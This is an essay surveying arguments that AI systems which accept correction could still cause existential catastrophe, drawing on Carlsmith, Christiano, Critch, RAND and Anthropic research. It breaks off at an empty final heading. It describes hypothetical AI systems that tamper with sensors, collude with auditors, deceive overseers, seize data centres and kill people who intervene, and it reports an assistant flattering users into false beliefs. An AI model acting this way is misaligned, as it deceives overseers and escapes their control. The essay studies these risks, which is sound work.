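# Could AI systems that never resist correction still cause an existential catastrophe?

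## What would count as existential, and what does it mean for AI never to resist correction?

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Philosophers and AI researchers have discussed advanced AI as a possible cause for more than two decades. In the best-known arguments, AI systems pursue goals their makers never intended, and deceive people, evade shutdown or seize resources to keep pursuing them. A smaller body of work addresses whether the catastrophe could happen without any of this, in a world where every AI system lets the people in charge switch it off, alter it or overrule it.

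Both sides of this dispute expect AI systems to exploit flawed measures of success. Developers and companies steer AI with proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as profit or reported satisfaction, and a capable system may find ways to raise the proxy that leave people worse off. The two sides disagree about what happens next. Sceptics think people will see the damage and repair it, as they have with other technologies, unless something intelligent is working against the repair. The dispute therefore depends largely on how the standard argument uses the idea of an AI that resists correction.

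### Power-seeking as a premise

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out what he regards as the core argument for concern about misaligned AI. It has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and all of them concern the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power (science, hacking, political strategy), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would bring them.
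2. Strong incentives exist to build and deploy such systems.
3. Building systems of this kind that would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
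6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5 percent, and a year later at more than 10 percent. The third premise introduces power-seeking, and the fourth and fifth depend on it. Without it, the argument leaves only strong incentives to deploy very capable machines, with no explanation of how they would cause a disaster. The machines could still be dangerous, because a false premise doesn't make the conclusion false, and Carlsmith himself says that his is not the only version of the worry. His percentages cover only the power-seeking route, which is the one most authors have studied. The survey of threat models in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) places his report among a series of works on power-seeking systems.

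Carlsmith made this choice because he thinks an existential outcome is much harder to explain if the AI does not seek power. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the cleanup. Similarly, an AI that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not defend that power when people move to take it away. One would therefore expect people to "notice, contain, and correct" the damage while it was still limited.

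This is a reasonable default, but it has two weaknesses. The first is the phrase about power the system already has, because people may give an AI so much power that it has no need to seek any. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a pathway to existential risk in which people deliberately deploy AI in nuclear command, power grids and financial systems, then lose control of those systems.

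The other weak point is the assumption that people will correct any system that does not resist. Carlsmith's own chapter on correction asks whether early, alarming failures would prompt an adequate response, and offers three reasons why they might not. One is that more capable systems learn which misbehaviour gets them caught. The other two would apply even to perfectly docile systems: recognising a problem is different from solving it, and some actors will press on for profit or advantage, which puts pressure on cautious ones to follow. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus formed in the 1980s, yet the problem is still growing, even though the climate does not resist correction. Carlsmith grants that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace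 to its source, which would make a response easier. He also mentions nuclear power and human cloning as technologies that societies have held back, and quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who expects that if progress is gradual people will see the trouble well before it gets out of hand, and presumably won't "plough ahead". Logically, then, the catastrophe does not require power-seeking. Whether it does in practice depends on how reliably people correct failures in systems that do not resist.

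Seeking power is also slightly different from resisting correction. An AI agent that rents extra computers without permission, but gives them up as soon as its operator objects, has sought power without resisting correction.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further and change what the word "control" refers to. Most writers mean control over an AI system. Chin and colleagues mean the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so that what people stand to lose is whatever they care about, a steady supply of food for instance. A farmer who cannot cook stays hungry after the best of harvests. On this account control takes four things:

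- the ability to set goals and to change them
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening
- enough capacity to cope with disturbances
- subordinate parts whose goals roughly agree with the overall one

Each can fail without any machine taking charge, and the paper stresses that disruption alone can cause humans to lose control, even if AI gains none. This concept of losing control therefore allows for a catastrophe in which AI never resists correction, but it is very broad. According to the paper, people have long been able to lose control in this sense through AI far below superhuman level, and most such losses are neither global nor permanent, so a further criterion is needed to identify the existential ones.

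### Size and permanence

The usual definitions come from philosophy. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, applied the term to outcomes that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compared these definitions with several others and found that "potential" needs careful definition. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but that has about a 1 percent chance of falling. Defining "potential" as the best future still possible would wrongly imply that humanity has lost none of it, because the best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover.

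Greaves prefers to count expected value, the average of the possible futures weighted by their probability. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

where E(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if C happens, E(X) its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once, and α a large fraction; Greaves suggests 90 percent, or perhaps 50. Put extinction at 0 and present prospects at 100. If the dictatorship is worth 0 while it lasts, and its fall would restore the full 100, its expected value is 1. The world has lost 99 of its 100 points, and the takeover counts. A remote hope of rescue does not turn an existential catastrophe into a recoverable one. A recoverable catastrophe is a disaster, however large, after which humanity keeps a realistic chance of regaining its former prospects.

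The formula alone would count even a temporary disaster as existential if it were bad enough. Greaves describes a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of them in torment. The sadist then dies, the victims leave no descendants, and from 2200 life goes on as before. The loss of value could exceed that of extinction. To exclude such cases, Greaves suggests adding a condition of permanence, which Bostrom's wording already contains.

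The size and permanence of a harm vary independently, and Bostrom's 2002 grid of risks has examples of each combination. A recession in one country is limited and temporary. The genocide of a single people is permanent but limited in reach, measured against all humanity. A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, would be vast and horrible, but Bostrom classes both as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. Human extinction would affect everyone and be permanent. People tend to misjudge the difference between these last two kinds of harm. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) notes that the world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population, and borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the larger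 gap between peace and the 99 percent war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because survivors of the 99 percent war could have a billion years of habitable Earth ahead of them.

An existential catastrophe can take three forms. The first is extinction. The second is permanent collapse, in which people survive but never rebuild a civilisation with comparable prospects. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which civilisation continues, perhaps in comfort, but humans have lost any meaningful influence over its course and any realistic way of regaining it. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives a similar list, but its third item is an "unrecoverable dystopia", a broader category that also includes bad worlds with some humans firmly in charge.

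Extinction, collapse and disempowerment each need a separate argument. Human populations are scattered and live in very different conditions, so anyone arguing that extinction would occur has to explain why no group anywhere would survive. For collapse, Bostrom asks for "an account of why recovery would not occur", since one might expect survivors to rebuild even after a thermonuclear war. For disempowerment, one has to show both that the loss of influence would last and that the resulting future would be far worse than the one people lost. Carlsmith makes the second claim a separate premise, his sixth, and Greaves notes that a world under some other intelligent and sentient species need not be a catastrophe, provided that lives in it go well.

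Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, turn the separation of size from permanence into simple bookkeeping:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

Here "catastrophe" means a civilisation-scale disaster that AI helps to bring about, and Q is the chance that humanity, having suffered it, still avoids every permanent outcome. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent and Q is 95 percent, the chance of an existential outcome by that route is 1 percent. The sceptics in effect hold that Q is very near one whenever no AI resists. The last term, which is easy to overlook, covers cases with no acute disaster, such as a slow transfer of decisions to machines that leaves people with formal authority but little real influence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and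 colleagues, 2025) also separates severity from persistence, and it allows that malfunctions could still cause a loss of control after researchers had solved alignment. But it plots twelve scenarios from the literature by economic impact, a measure that would hardly register a loss of influence in a society that stayed prosperous, and it leaves out disempowerment as too uncertain for its method.

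### Three strengths of the premise

"Never resists correction" can be a stronger or weaker claim. In the weakest sense, it means that an AI never obstructs the people in charge of it when they shut it down, alter it or overrule it. It does not copy itself elsewhere to survive, lie to its operators to keep them from intervening, or sabotage its replacement. This excludes the rogue systems in most stories of AI takeover, but it does not guarantee that an order will work. Carlsmith's example of nuclear contamination does not resist either, yet it cannot be ordered to stop. A non-resisting AI might keep running because a fault blocks the command, or because its owner has lost track of some of the copies.

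Every copy of an obedient AI also stops when its operators tell it to and accepts the changes they order. This rules out runaway software, but it doesn't stop effects already out in the world, such as an engineered virus or a bank run, and it offers no protection until somebody gives the order.

Corrigibility is a still stronger condition, because a corrigible AI also helps its overseers understand and correct it. If it can tell that its investment advice is ruining pensioners, it reports this without being asked. This rules out failures that the AI can see and people cannot, as long as people listen. Two kinds of failure remain possible: mistakes that the AI shares with its makers, and damage that people hear about and decide to tolerate.

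These properties don't determine how well the AI does its ordinary work. They are separate from what researchers call intent alignment, which is whether the AI tries to do what its user or operator wants. A system can accept every correction and still pursue a bad proxy for what they want between corrections.

The weakest sense of never resisting correction has an unclear boundary. An AI judged by the reading on a pollution sensor might learn to tamper with the sensor. It would not be trying to escape correction, but the tampering would hide the pollution from the people who would otherwise have corrected it. Scenarios that depend on such tampering are borderline cases, and a critic could fairly call the tampering a form of resistance. A scenario that still works when every AI is corrigible is much harder to dismiss, because better-behaved AI would not prevent it.

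In all three senses, moreover, the AI yields to somebody in particular. Chin and colleagues observe that control is relative, so that one group may have it in the very situation in which another has lost it. A company's AI that obeys the company gives its customers no off switch, nor the people downwind of its factories. Greaves has a harsher example, a world dictatorship that powerful AI has made permanent, where only the inner circle knows that it cannot fall and everyone else goes on hoping. Nothing in the story requires the AI to disobey anyone. It may accept every correction from the inner circle, and the rest of humanity has no standing to make one. (Whether rule by a few people would always count as existential is a further question.)

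### The five steps of correction

To undo a harm that an AI system is causing, people must notice the failure, want to fix it, agree to act, carry out the fix, and be able to live without what they switch off. The first four conditions roughly follow Chin and colleagues' loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The fifth is easy to forget because a machine that stops on command appears to be under control.

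In an imaginary hospital, an AI schedules the operations. It is judged by the number of operations per week, so it learns to favour short, simple ones. Patients with complicated illnesses wait longer, and some die. Because the weekly figure is excellent, the managers may not notice the harm for a long time, and if the hospital earns a fee for each operation, they may have little desire to find out. Once they do, the surgeons, the insurers and the health ministry have to agree on what to do instead. Then someone shuts the AI down, and it stops at once without protest. But the last human schedulers left six years ago and no one else learned the job, so the next morning nobody knows who is due in which operating theatre, and by noon the managers have turned the system back on.

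Non-resistance removed only one obstacle to the fourth step for this hospital, the possibility that the machine would resist when someone pressed the button. A corrigible system would also have helped with the first step by reporting what it was doing to the complicated cases, and it might have offered to train new schedulers. But it could not have made the managers care or the insurers agree.

The hospital can recover by borrowing staff from the next town, running at half capacity for a few months and teaching people the work again. The same failure would come closer to an existential catastrophe if it hit every hospital, farm, bank and ministry at once, leaving nowhere to borrow staff from. Even then, calling it existential would require showing why people could not relearn the work over years or decades.

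## Could people fail to notice that correction is needed?

The hospital managers could have changed their scheduling AI at any time in those years, but they didn't because the one figure they watched looked excellent. If the same thing happened to a whole society, AI could obey every order and still do enormous damage, because the people in charge would not know that it needed correcting. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has written two well-known stories about how this might happen, one of which depends much more than the other on machines that resist correction.

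### Measures that drift away from what people want

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Trial and error is enough for persuasion, because someone can try many messages, quickly measure which ones work, and keep those. Helping Bob decide is harder because no quick measure shows whether the help was any good, so the helper has to understand why the advice should lead to a good result. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well.

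Institutions already favour what they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because it can search through vast numbers of strategies for those that improve a measured result. In his scenario, the proxies work fairly well for a time, and companies that pursue profit mostly deliver things people want. Later, profit comes mainly from manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces that aim to reduce complaints and make people feel safer end up suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. Investors grow rich on paper and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers only persuade them that they have had an effect.

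People notice some of this, and for a while they fix the problems by improving the measures and restricting the worst abuses. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for people to work out unaided, so they hand that work to AI too, and that AI needs a measurable target of its own. Christiano thinks that people's reasoning and discussion about the future they want have a powerful influence today. In the story, they lose that influence because reasoning developed through trial and error is so much better at getting results.

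People never all agree that things have gone wrong. Many have a vague sense of it, and populist movements demand reform without knowing what to reform. Educated people disagree, and both sides have respectable arguments, because incomes are rising and the abuses look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Eventually humans have no real influence over where society goes, and if that lasted, they would be permanently disempowered.

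Part II of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, so it falls outside the premise that no AI resists correction. Part I mostly fits the premise, because a company's AI that deceives customers to raise profits is still obeying the company. But some of the deception targets the people who are supposed to be in charge, such as the investors. Late in the story, the combined efforts of millions of AI systems also work against any large attempt at repair, which is resistance even if no single system set out to resist.

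Christiano later said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that people could not undo such changes, both because they would have no other options and because the system they had built could stop them. The second reason does not apply to AI systems that never resist correction, but the first still does, and it is the hospital's difficulty on a larger scale.

### Where the machines begin to resist

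Christiano's second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), is more detailed. He describes it as somewhat pessimistic about the difficulty of alignment and optimistic about society's competence, with a worse outcome than he expects.

The scenario begins with an economic boom. AI runs factories, shipping and construction, chooses investments and designs weapons. Soon people can't tell why one robot design is better than another, so they judge by whether shareholders get paid, customers like the products, and cities stay safe in simulated wars.

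Early on, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy fakes the signals coming out of it. People catch all three failures and respond sensibly. They penalise AIs for fraud discovered later, audit the auditors, and add satellites and cameras so that no single corrupted signal can fool them. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that would look bad to people in a year's time.

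The corrections work so well that people rely on them long after they stop understanding them. When drones can kidnap and extort people without anyone knowing who sent them, new rules and extensive surveillance solve the problem. Hardly anyone can explain how the rules work, but people can see that nobody is dying. They live in better houses and are healthier and happier in every way they can measure.

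By this stage, people also have no useful source of warnings. An AI auditor trained to be trusting reports that all is well, while one trained to be sceptical always reports a danger but can't demonstrate it in terms people understand. Inspectors who take a factory apart can't understand its components, so they can't tell whether it makes consumer goods or weapons.

Machines openly resist in one paragraph near the end. They insert security flaws into some sensors, destroy others, seize data centres and replace the incoming data with data that always looks good. They stop or kill the humans who try to intervene. The colluding factory and the war-game drones show earlier signs of this. They fooled the people checking on them, but people found out and the systems accepted the correction.

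Without that paragraph, the story ends very differently. The cameras still show what is in front of them, and Christiano himself says that people would have foreseen and prevented any catastrophe that was going to appear on camera. Nobody seizes the data centres, and an order to shut down still works. Society depends on an economy it doesn't understand and has run out of ideas for better measures, and people could suffer terribly from a mistake they failed to foresee. But the sabotage and the killing are what made the catastrophe permanent in the story, and nothing in the earlier stages would do that.

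People could lose their understanding of what is happening even if no AI system misbehaves. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano points out that AI systems may have seen far more data about their own field than any human, think faster, and exist in great numbers. At present, a person who deploys an AI system often has to learn the field quite well first, but AI may take over that work too. The danger depends on how fast this happens. In the 2021 story, events go from somewhat strange to incomprehensible in about three years. Christiano thinks a much slower version would be significantly less frightening, because people could work on the problems as they arose.

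### Would the damage show?

The obvious objection is that failures which hurt people usually become visible. People know when they have lost their savings, even without accurate statistics, and people who are robbed or hungry complain, vote and sue. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether measures are likely enough to drift away from what people want to be worth worrying about, though it doesn't claim that any of its three objections is decisive. Another objection is that this drift should appear early, in small and correctable forms, because companies already use machine learning to pursue clicks, sales and approval.

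A second objection is that Christiano's stories don't show that well-intentioned AI could leave people so badly misinformed. The auditors in the 2021 story are useless because their makers trained them to reassure or to alarm. A truthful auditor would explain as well as it could what the factory made, how the sensors might fail, and how sure it was. The stories assume that nobody has managed to build one, and *What failure looks like* presents its problems as the most important ones if people fail to achieve intent alignment. The stories do show that AI can obey orders and still misinform people. This claim is narrower, but it matters as long as developers find obedience easier to produce than honesty.

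Both objections are strongest against harms that somebody feels or that the AI can recognise as harms. They are weaker when people lose influence without being hurt, perhaps while getting exactly what they asked for.

### Counting who decides

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, offers a way to track a loss of influence that nobody feels. The model draws on social choice theory, the study of collective decision processes and procedures (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

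The central idea is the decisive coalition. A group is usually called decisive over a choice if, whenever all its members want the same option, they get it regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

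In a hypothetical five-person planning committee that decides by majority, any three, four or all five members can settle a matter, which makes 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 decisive coalitions. The ten groups of three are minimal, and all are entirely human. Moon and Boudreaux describe three mechanisms by which AI could change this.

Human disenfranchisement means fewer people take part. Suppose the city abolishes two of its five seats because software now handles the routine cases. Two votes out of three are now enough, so only four coalitions are decisive, and the smallest have two members instead of three.

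AI enfranchisement gives AI systems a formal part in the decision. If the city keeps five seats but fills three of them with AI, there are still 16 decisive coalitions and the ten minimal ones still have three members. The change shows only in who belongs to them:

| Members of the minimal coalition | Number of coalitions |
|---|---|
| Three AI systems | 1 |
| Two AI systems and one human | 6 |
| One AI system and two humans | 3 |
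| Humans only | 0 |

The two remaining people cannot decide anything without an AI's vote, while the three AI systems can decide everything by themselves.

The last mechanism is agenda control, in which AI has no vote but chooses the options people see. Suppose all five members are human again, and an empty plot could become a park, housing or a car park. Two members prefer the park, then housing, then the car park. Two prefer housing, then the car park, then the park. The fifth prefers the car park, then the park, then housing. If the members vote on two options at a time, the park beats housing by 3 to 2, housing beats the car park by 4 to 1, and the car park beats the park by 3 to 2. An AI that shortlists two of the three options can therefore make any of them win, even though every member votes freely and sincerely.

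Counting the voters would not reveal the problem, because all 16 decisive coalitions are still human. The loss appears only when one counts the option missing from the shortlist, which the five members could not choose even if they all wanted it. Benjamin Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), called this mechanism practically invisible for that reason. An AI could cause this without scheming, for example by dropping the plan it expects to draw the most complaints because somebody once told it to keep complaints down.

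Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one AI handles. These are sensible things to record, but a falling override rate is hard to interpret because it could mean either that people have stopped checking or that the recommendations have improved. An organisation could tell the difference by planting a few bad recommendations and seeing whether anyone catches them.

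The model also has a formal end state, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. This describes how concentrated power is, and the coalition could as easily be one human dictator as a group of AI systems. Nor does the mathematics by itself make the state permanent. Boudreaux gives practical reasons why it might be: the AI systems might not hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive. The first of these breaks the premise, but the other two do not. (RAND also advises organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making.)

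### How much judgement people already hand over

The evidence so far concerns individuals rather than committees. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The ratings measured potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does afterwards.

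Anthropic published approximate rates:

| What the conversation risked | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that a conspiracy was watching them, told them their partners were abusive, or wrote messages that users appeared to send word for word. Users usually sought these responses, asking whether they were wrong or what to say next, and seldom argued with the answer. Anthropic described users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude as going along with it.

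The user ratings are the most relevant to Christiano's story. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted on the AI's words or judgements against their own values, often with regret, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them. In the latter case, user approval is a proxy that misses a harm because the people harmed don't know about it. Sharma and colleagues connect their framework to Christiano's account of getting what you measure.

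Developers can use such approval to train AI, so the researchers also tested a preference model, a system that scores possible answers during training. They used 360 artificial prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers the model scored highest did not make such replies much more or less common. This result is better than raw user approval would suggest, but the preference model did not correct the problem either.

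These numbers could be too high or too low. The AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is not very exact on a four-level scale. When the rate is below one in a thousand, even a small share of false alarms can inflate it substantially. But the researchers could also have missed harms, because they could confirm one only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018 percent, and think these are probably lower bounds. Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

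Sharma and colleagues cite experiments by others that support the same conclusion. In a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions expressed in the finished text. In 2025 work by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked with flattering AI became less willing to repair their quarrels. All this shows that people can lose some of their own judgement without noticing or minding, but not that a society would do so about its most important decisions, where opponents, journalists and courts also have a say.

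### Failures that honest reports would miss

A truthful AI would prevent many of these failures. Flattery was the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs, and a truthful assistant would not tell a frightened person that the neighbours were spies. On the planning committee, it would mention the option it had left out and explain why. That is easy with three options, but with forty thousand, somebody has to decide which omissions to mention, and if the AI decides, it still controls part of the agenda.

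The AI can also share a blind spot with its makers. If neither has thought to measure some slow effect of a new material, neither can report it. Such harm usually becomes noticeable eventually, so the blind spot delays correction instead of preventing it. The harm becomes existential only if it is beyond repair by then.

People may also receive an accurate report and do nothing because something else seems more urgent. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that visible crises would draw money and experts away from slow structural problems until institutions could no longer deal with those problems. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These estimates follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not much use as forecasts. The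 mechanism is plausible, but governments do sometimes prepare for future problems, for example by funding vaccines, flood defences and pension reserves.

Honest reporting helps least when everyone knows the facts but nobody sees them as evidence of a failure. An AI could truthfully tell a city council that the council had accepted 98 percent of its recommendations unchanged last year. One councillor would see this as a warning and another as a sign that the system worked well. More measurement would not settle their disagreement, which is about how much it matters that people make the decisions themselves.

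Noticing that correction is needed becomes harder still if AI has shaped the standards by which people judge. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements in their main sample, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so. Someone who has asked an AI since childhood what is fair may have no earlier opinion to compare with the present one. If a whole generation grew up like this, people might never discover the failure, which makes this the best candidate for a permanent failure to notice. It is also the most disputable candidate, because parents, schools and churches have always shaped children's values, and few people would call every resulting change a loss. To count it as an existential catastrophe, one would have to show that the new values made the future far worse, and that later generations could not reason their way to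 better ones even if they could debate the question with truthful AI.

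## How could competition cause catastrophe if every AI accepts correction?

People might leave their AI systems running even if they noticed that their economy was becoming dangerous and the systems would stop on command. Each company could reason that if it switched off its own AI, its rivals would carry on, so it would go out of business without removing the danger. The best-known stories of this kind come from the AI researcher Andrew Critch and are set in multipolar scenarios, futures in which many powerful actors and AI systems interact and none is dominant.

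### Processes that continue whoever takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Critch calls this process robust because it continues even if someone interferes with one of the participants. The walkers also change places along the way. Those at the front tend to choose the route and those at the back tend to follow. The process is agent-agnostic because it needs somebody to lead, but it hardly matters who. A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, has both properties.

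Critch suspects that aligning or shutting down one AI system or one company would not stop some processes that could end in human extinction. It might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies operate. Similarly, someone who wants to keep one person from walking to a restaurant with friends may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to pull that person away.

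Critch thinks a process this robust probably has a control loop behind it, a mechanism that counteracts departures from the usual course. Among the walkers, that mechanism might be the wish to eat together, and in a market it is competition. A company that keeps its slow human managers loses customers to faster rivals, then either automates or shrinks. Either way, the economy becomes more automated, although nobody planned it. Critch advises against thinking of such a process as an agent with aims of its own.

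A RAAP need not be harmful. Critch says that high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents, also depend on RAAPs. A RAAP is not necessarily permanent either. A group walking to a restaurant keeps going when one member wanders off, but everyone would turn round if the restaurant had burned down. If a process is a RAAP, small, local interference will fail to stop it, but the definition doesn't specify how large an intervention would succeed.

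### The Production Web

In version 1a of Critch's main story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing companies turn it into software that advises managers. The managers find that it can direct their staff without them. The software takes over management jobs in nearly every industry, sometimes including the chief executive's, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

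The most automated companies negotiate and close deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form the production web, a network that can run without input from any company outside it. One member develops software that does engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers have left with generous retirement packages.

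Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its industry, but its actual objectives lie in a huge set of numerical parameters that nobody can interpret. Because banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. People can buy many goods very cheaply, so it is hard to persuade a court that the companies are harming anyone. Even worried board members can't tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it.

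Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are "pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs", and people can't stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

Versions 1b and 1c change who does what:

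| | 1a | 1b | 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that AI takes over first | Management | Engineering | Management |
| Banks | Companies bypass them | As in 1a | Some automate and keep up |
| Governments | Can't follow what the companies do | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, then compete for business by loosening the rules |
| Attempt at a shutdown | People find they can't stop the companies | As in 1a | Governments see no way to do it without civil war |
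| Ending | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

In all three versions, companies must automate or fall behind, and humans lose control of production and then die. Critch argues that it doesn't matter whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, or whether machines replace the banks or the banks automate themselves, as long as something does the work at machine speed. The stories illustrate agent-agnosticism well, but they aren't evidence that a real economy would behave this way, because Critch chose their endings.

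Correcting one company's AI might barely change how an industry operates, even if the AI obeys. Suppose ten freight companies let AI systems negotiate their contracts. One board becomes uneasy and orders its AI to wait for a human signature on each contract. The AI complies at once, but a contract now takes two days instead of a minute, and customers move to the other nine companies. A year later, the cautious company has either dropped the signature requirement or lost most of its business, and AI systems are again negotiating nearly all the country's freight contracts without supervision.

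A law that required a signature from all ten companies would remove the disadvantage of being cautious, at least until foreign companies offered to work without one. In Version 1c, countries face the same pressure. Those with looser rules attract production-web companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

All this assumes fierce competition. In a review published with Critch's essay, one reader points out that the stories require much of the economy to always adopt the most efficient option, but large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. Christiano also doubts that competition would be strong enough to push human interests aside.

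### Earlier versions of the idea

One of several predecessors Critch names is "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everybody hates it. His answer is Moloch, the name of an ancient god, by which he means that no one in particular does.

Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) is closer to the Production Web. It describes a hypothetical company that makes batteries for electric cars. An algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers and another algorithm replaces the chief executive. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, which now makes batteries for lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies, instead of for family cars. Every step makes business sense. If the same thing happened everywhere, the economy could grow enormously without serving anybody.

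Alexander is less sure than Critch that such a loop would form. He argues that the first companies exist to sell to people, the next to supply those companies, and so on. Every supply chain should therefore lead back to a human customer, since no one has a reason to pay for a loop that never reaches one. Chains of ownership should likewise end in human shareholders. Alexander can see humans dropping out only by accident, for example if a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from the nearest consumer and each layer slightly misjudged what the next one wanted. Critch's story therefore has to explain why the people at the end of the chain stop mattering, and in version 1a the explanation is mostly that the companies' objectives are unreadable.

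Political scientists use the more general term "structural" for harms of this kind. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observe that most analysts sort the dangers into misuse, where somebody uses AI maliciously, and accidents, where AI behaves in ways nobody intended. They add a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes people's incentives and how incentives shape the use of technology. They compare this to asking why a slope became so steep instead of what set off the avalanche. In many situations, they argue, the risk would stay about the same even if one person or company behaved differently.

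Their example from AI is a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed someone. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Better engineering alone would not have removed that pressure.

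Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, call this essentially Critch's idea. They also warn against treating structural risk as a separate category, because incentives contribute to many accidents and cases of misuse. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the danger from AI is structural, though one can ask how much of a particular danger would disappear if the incentives changed. The same caution applies here, because making every AI accept correction changes far more than one participant's behaviour. It could therefore reduce structural risk considerably, even though it would leave the owners' incentives unchanged.

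### What Critch would change

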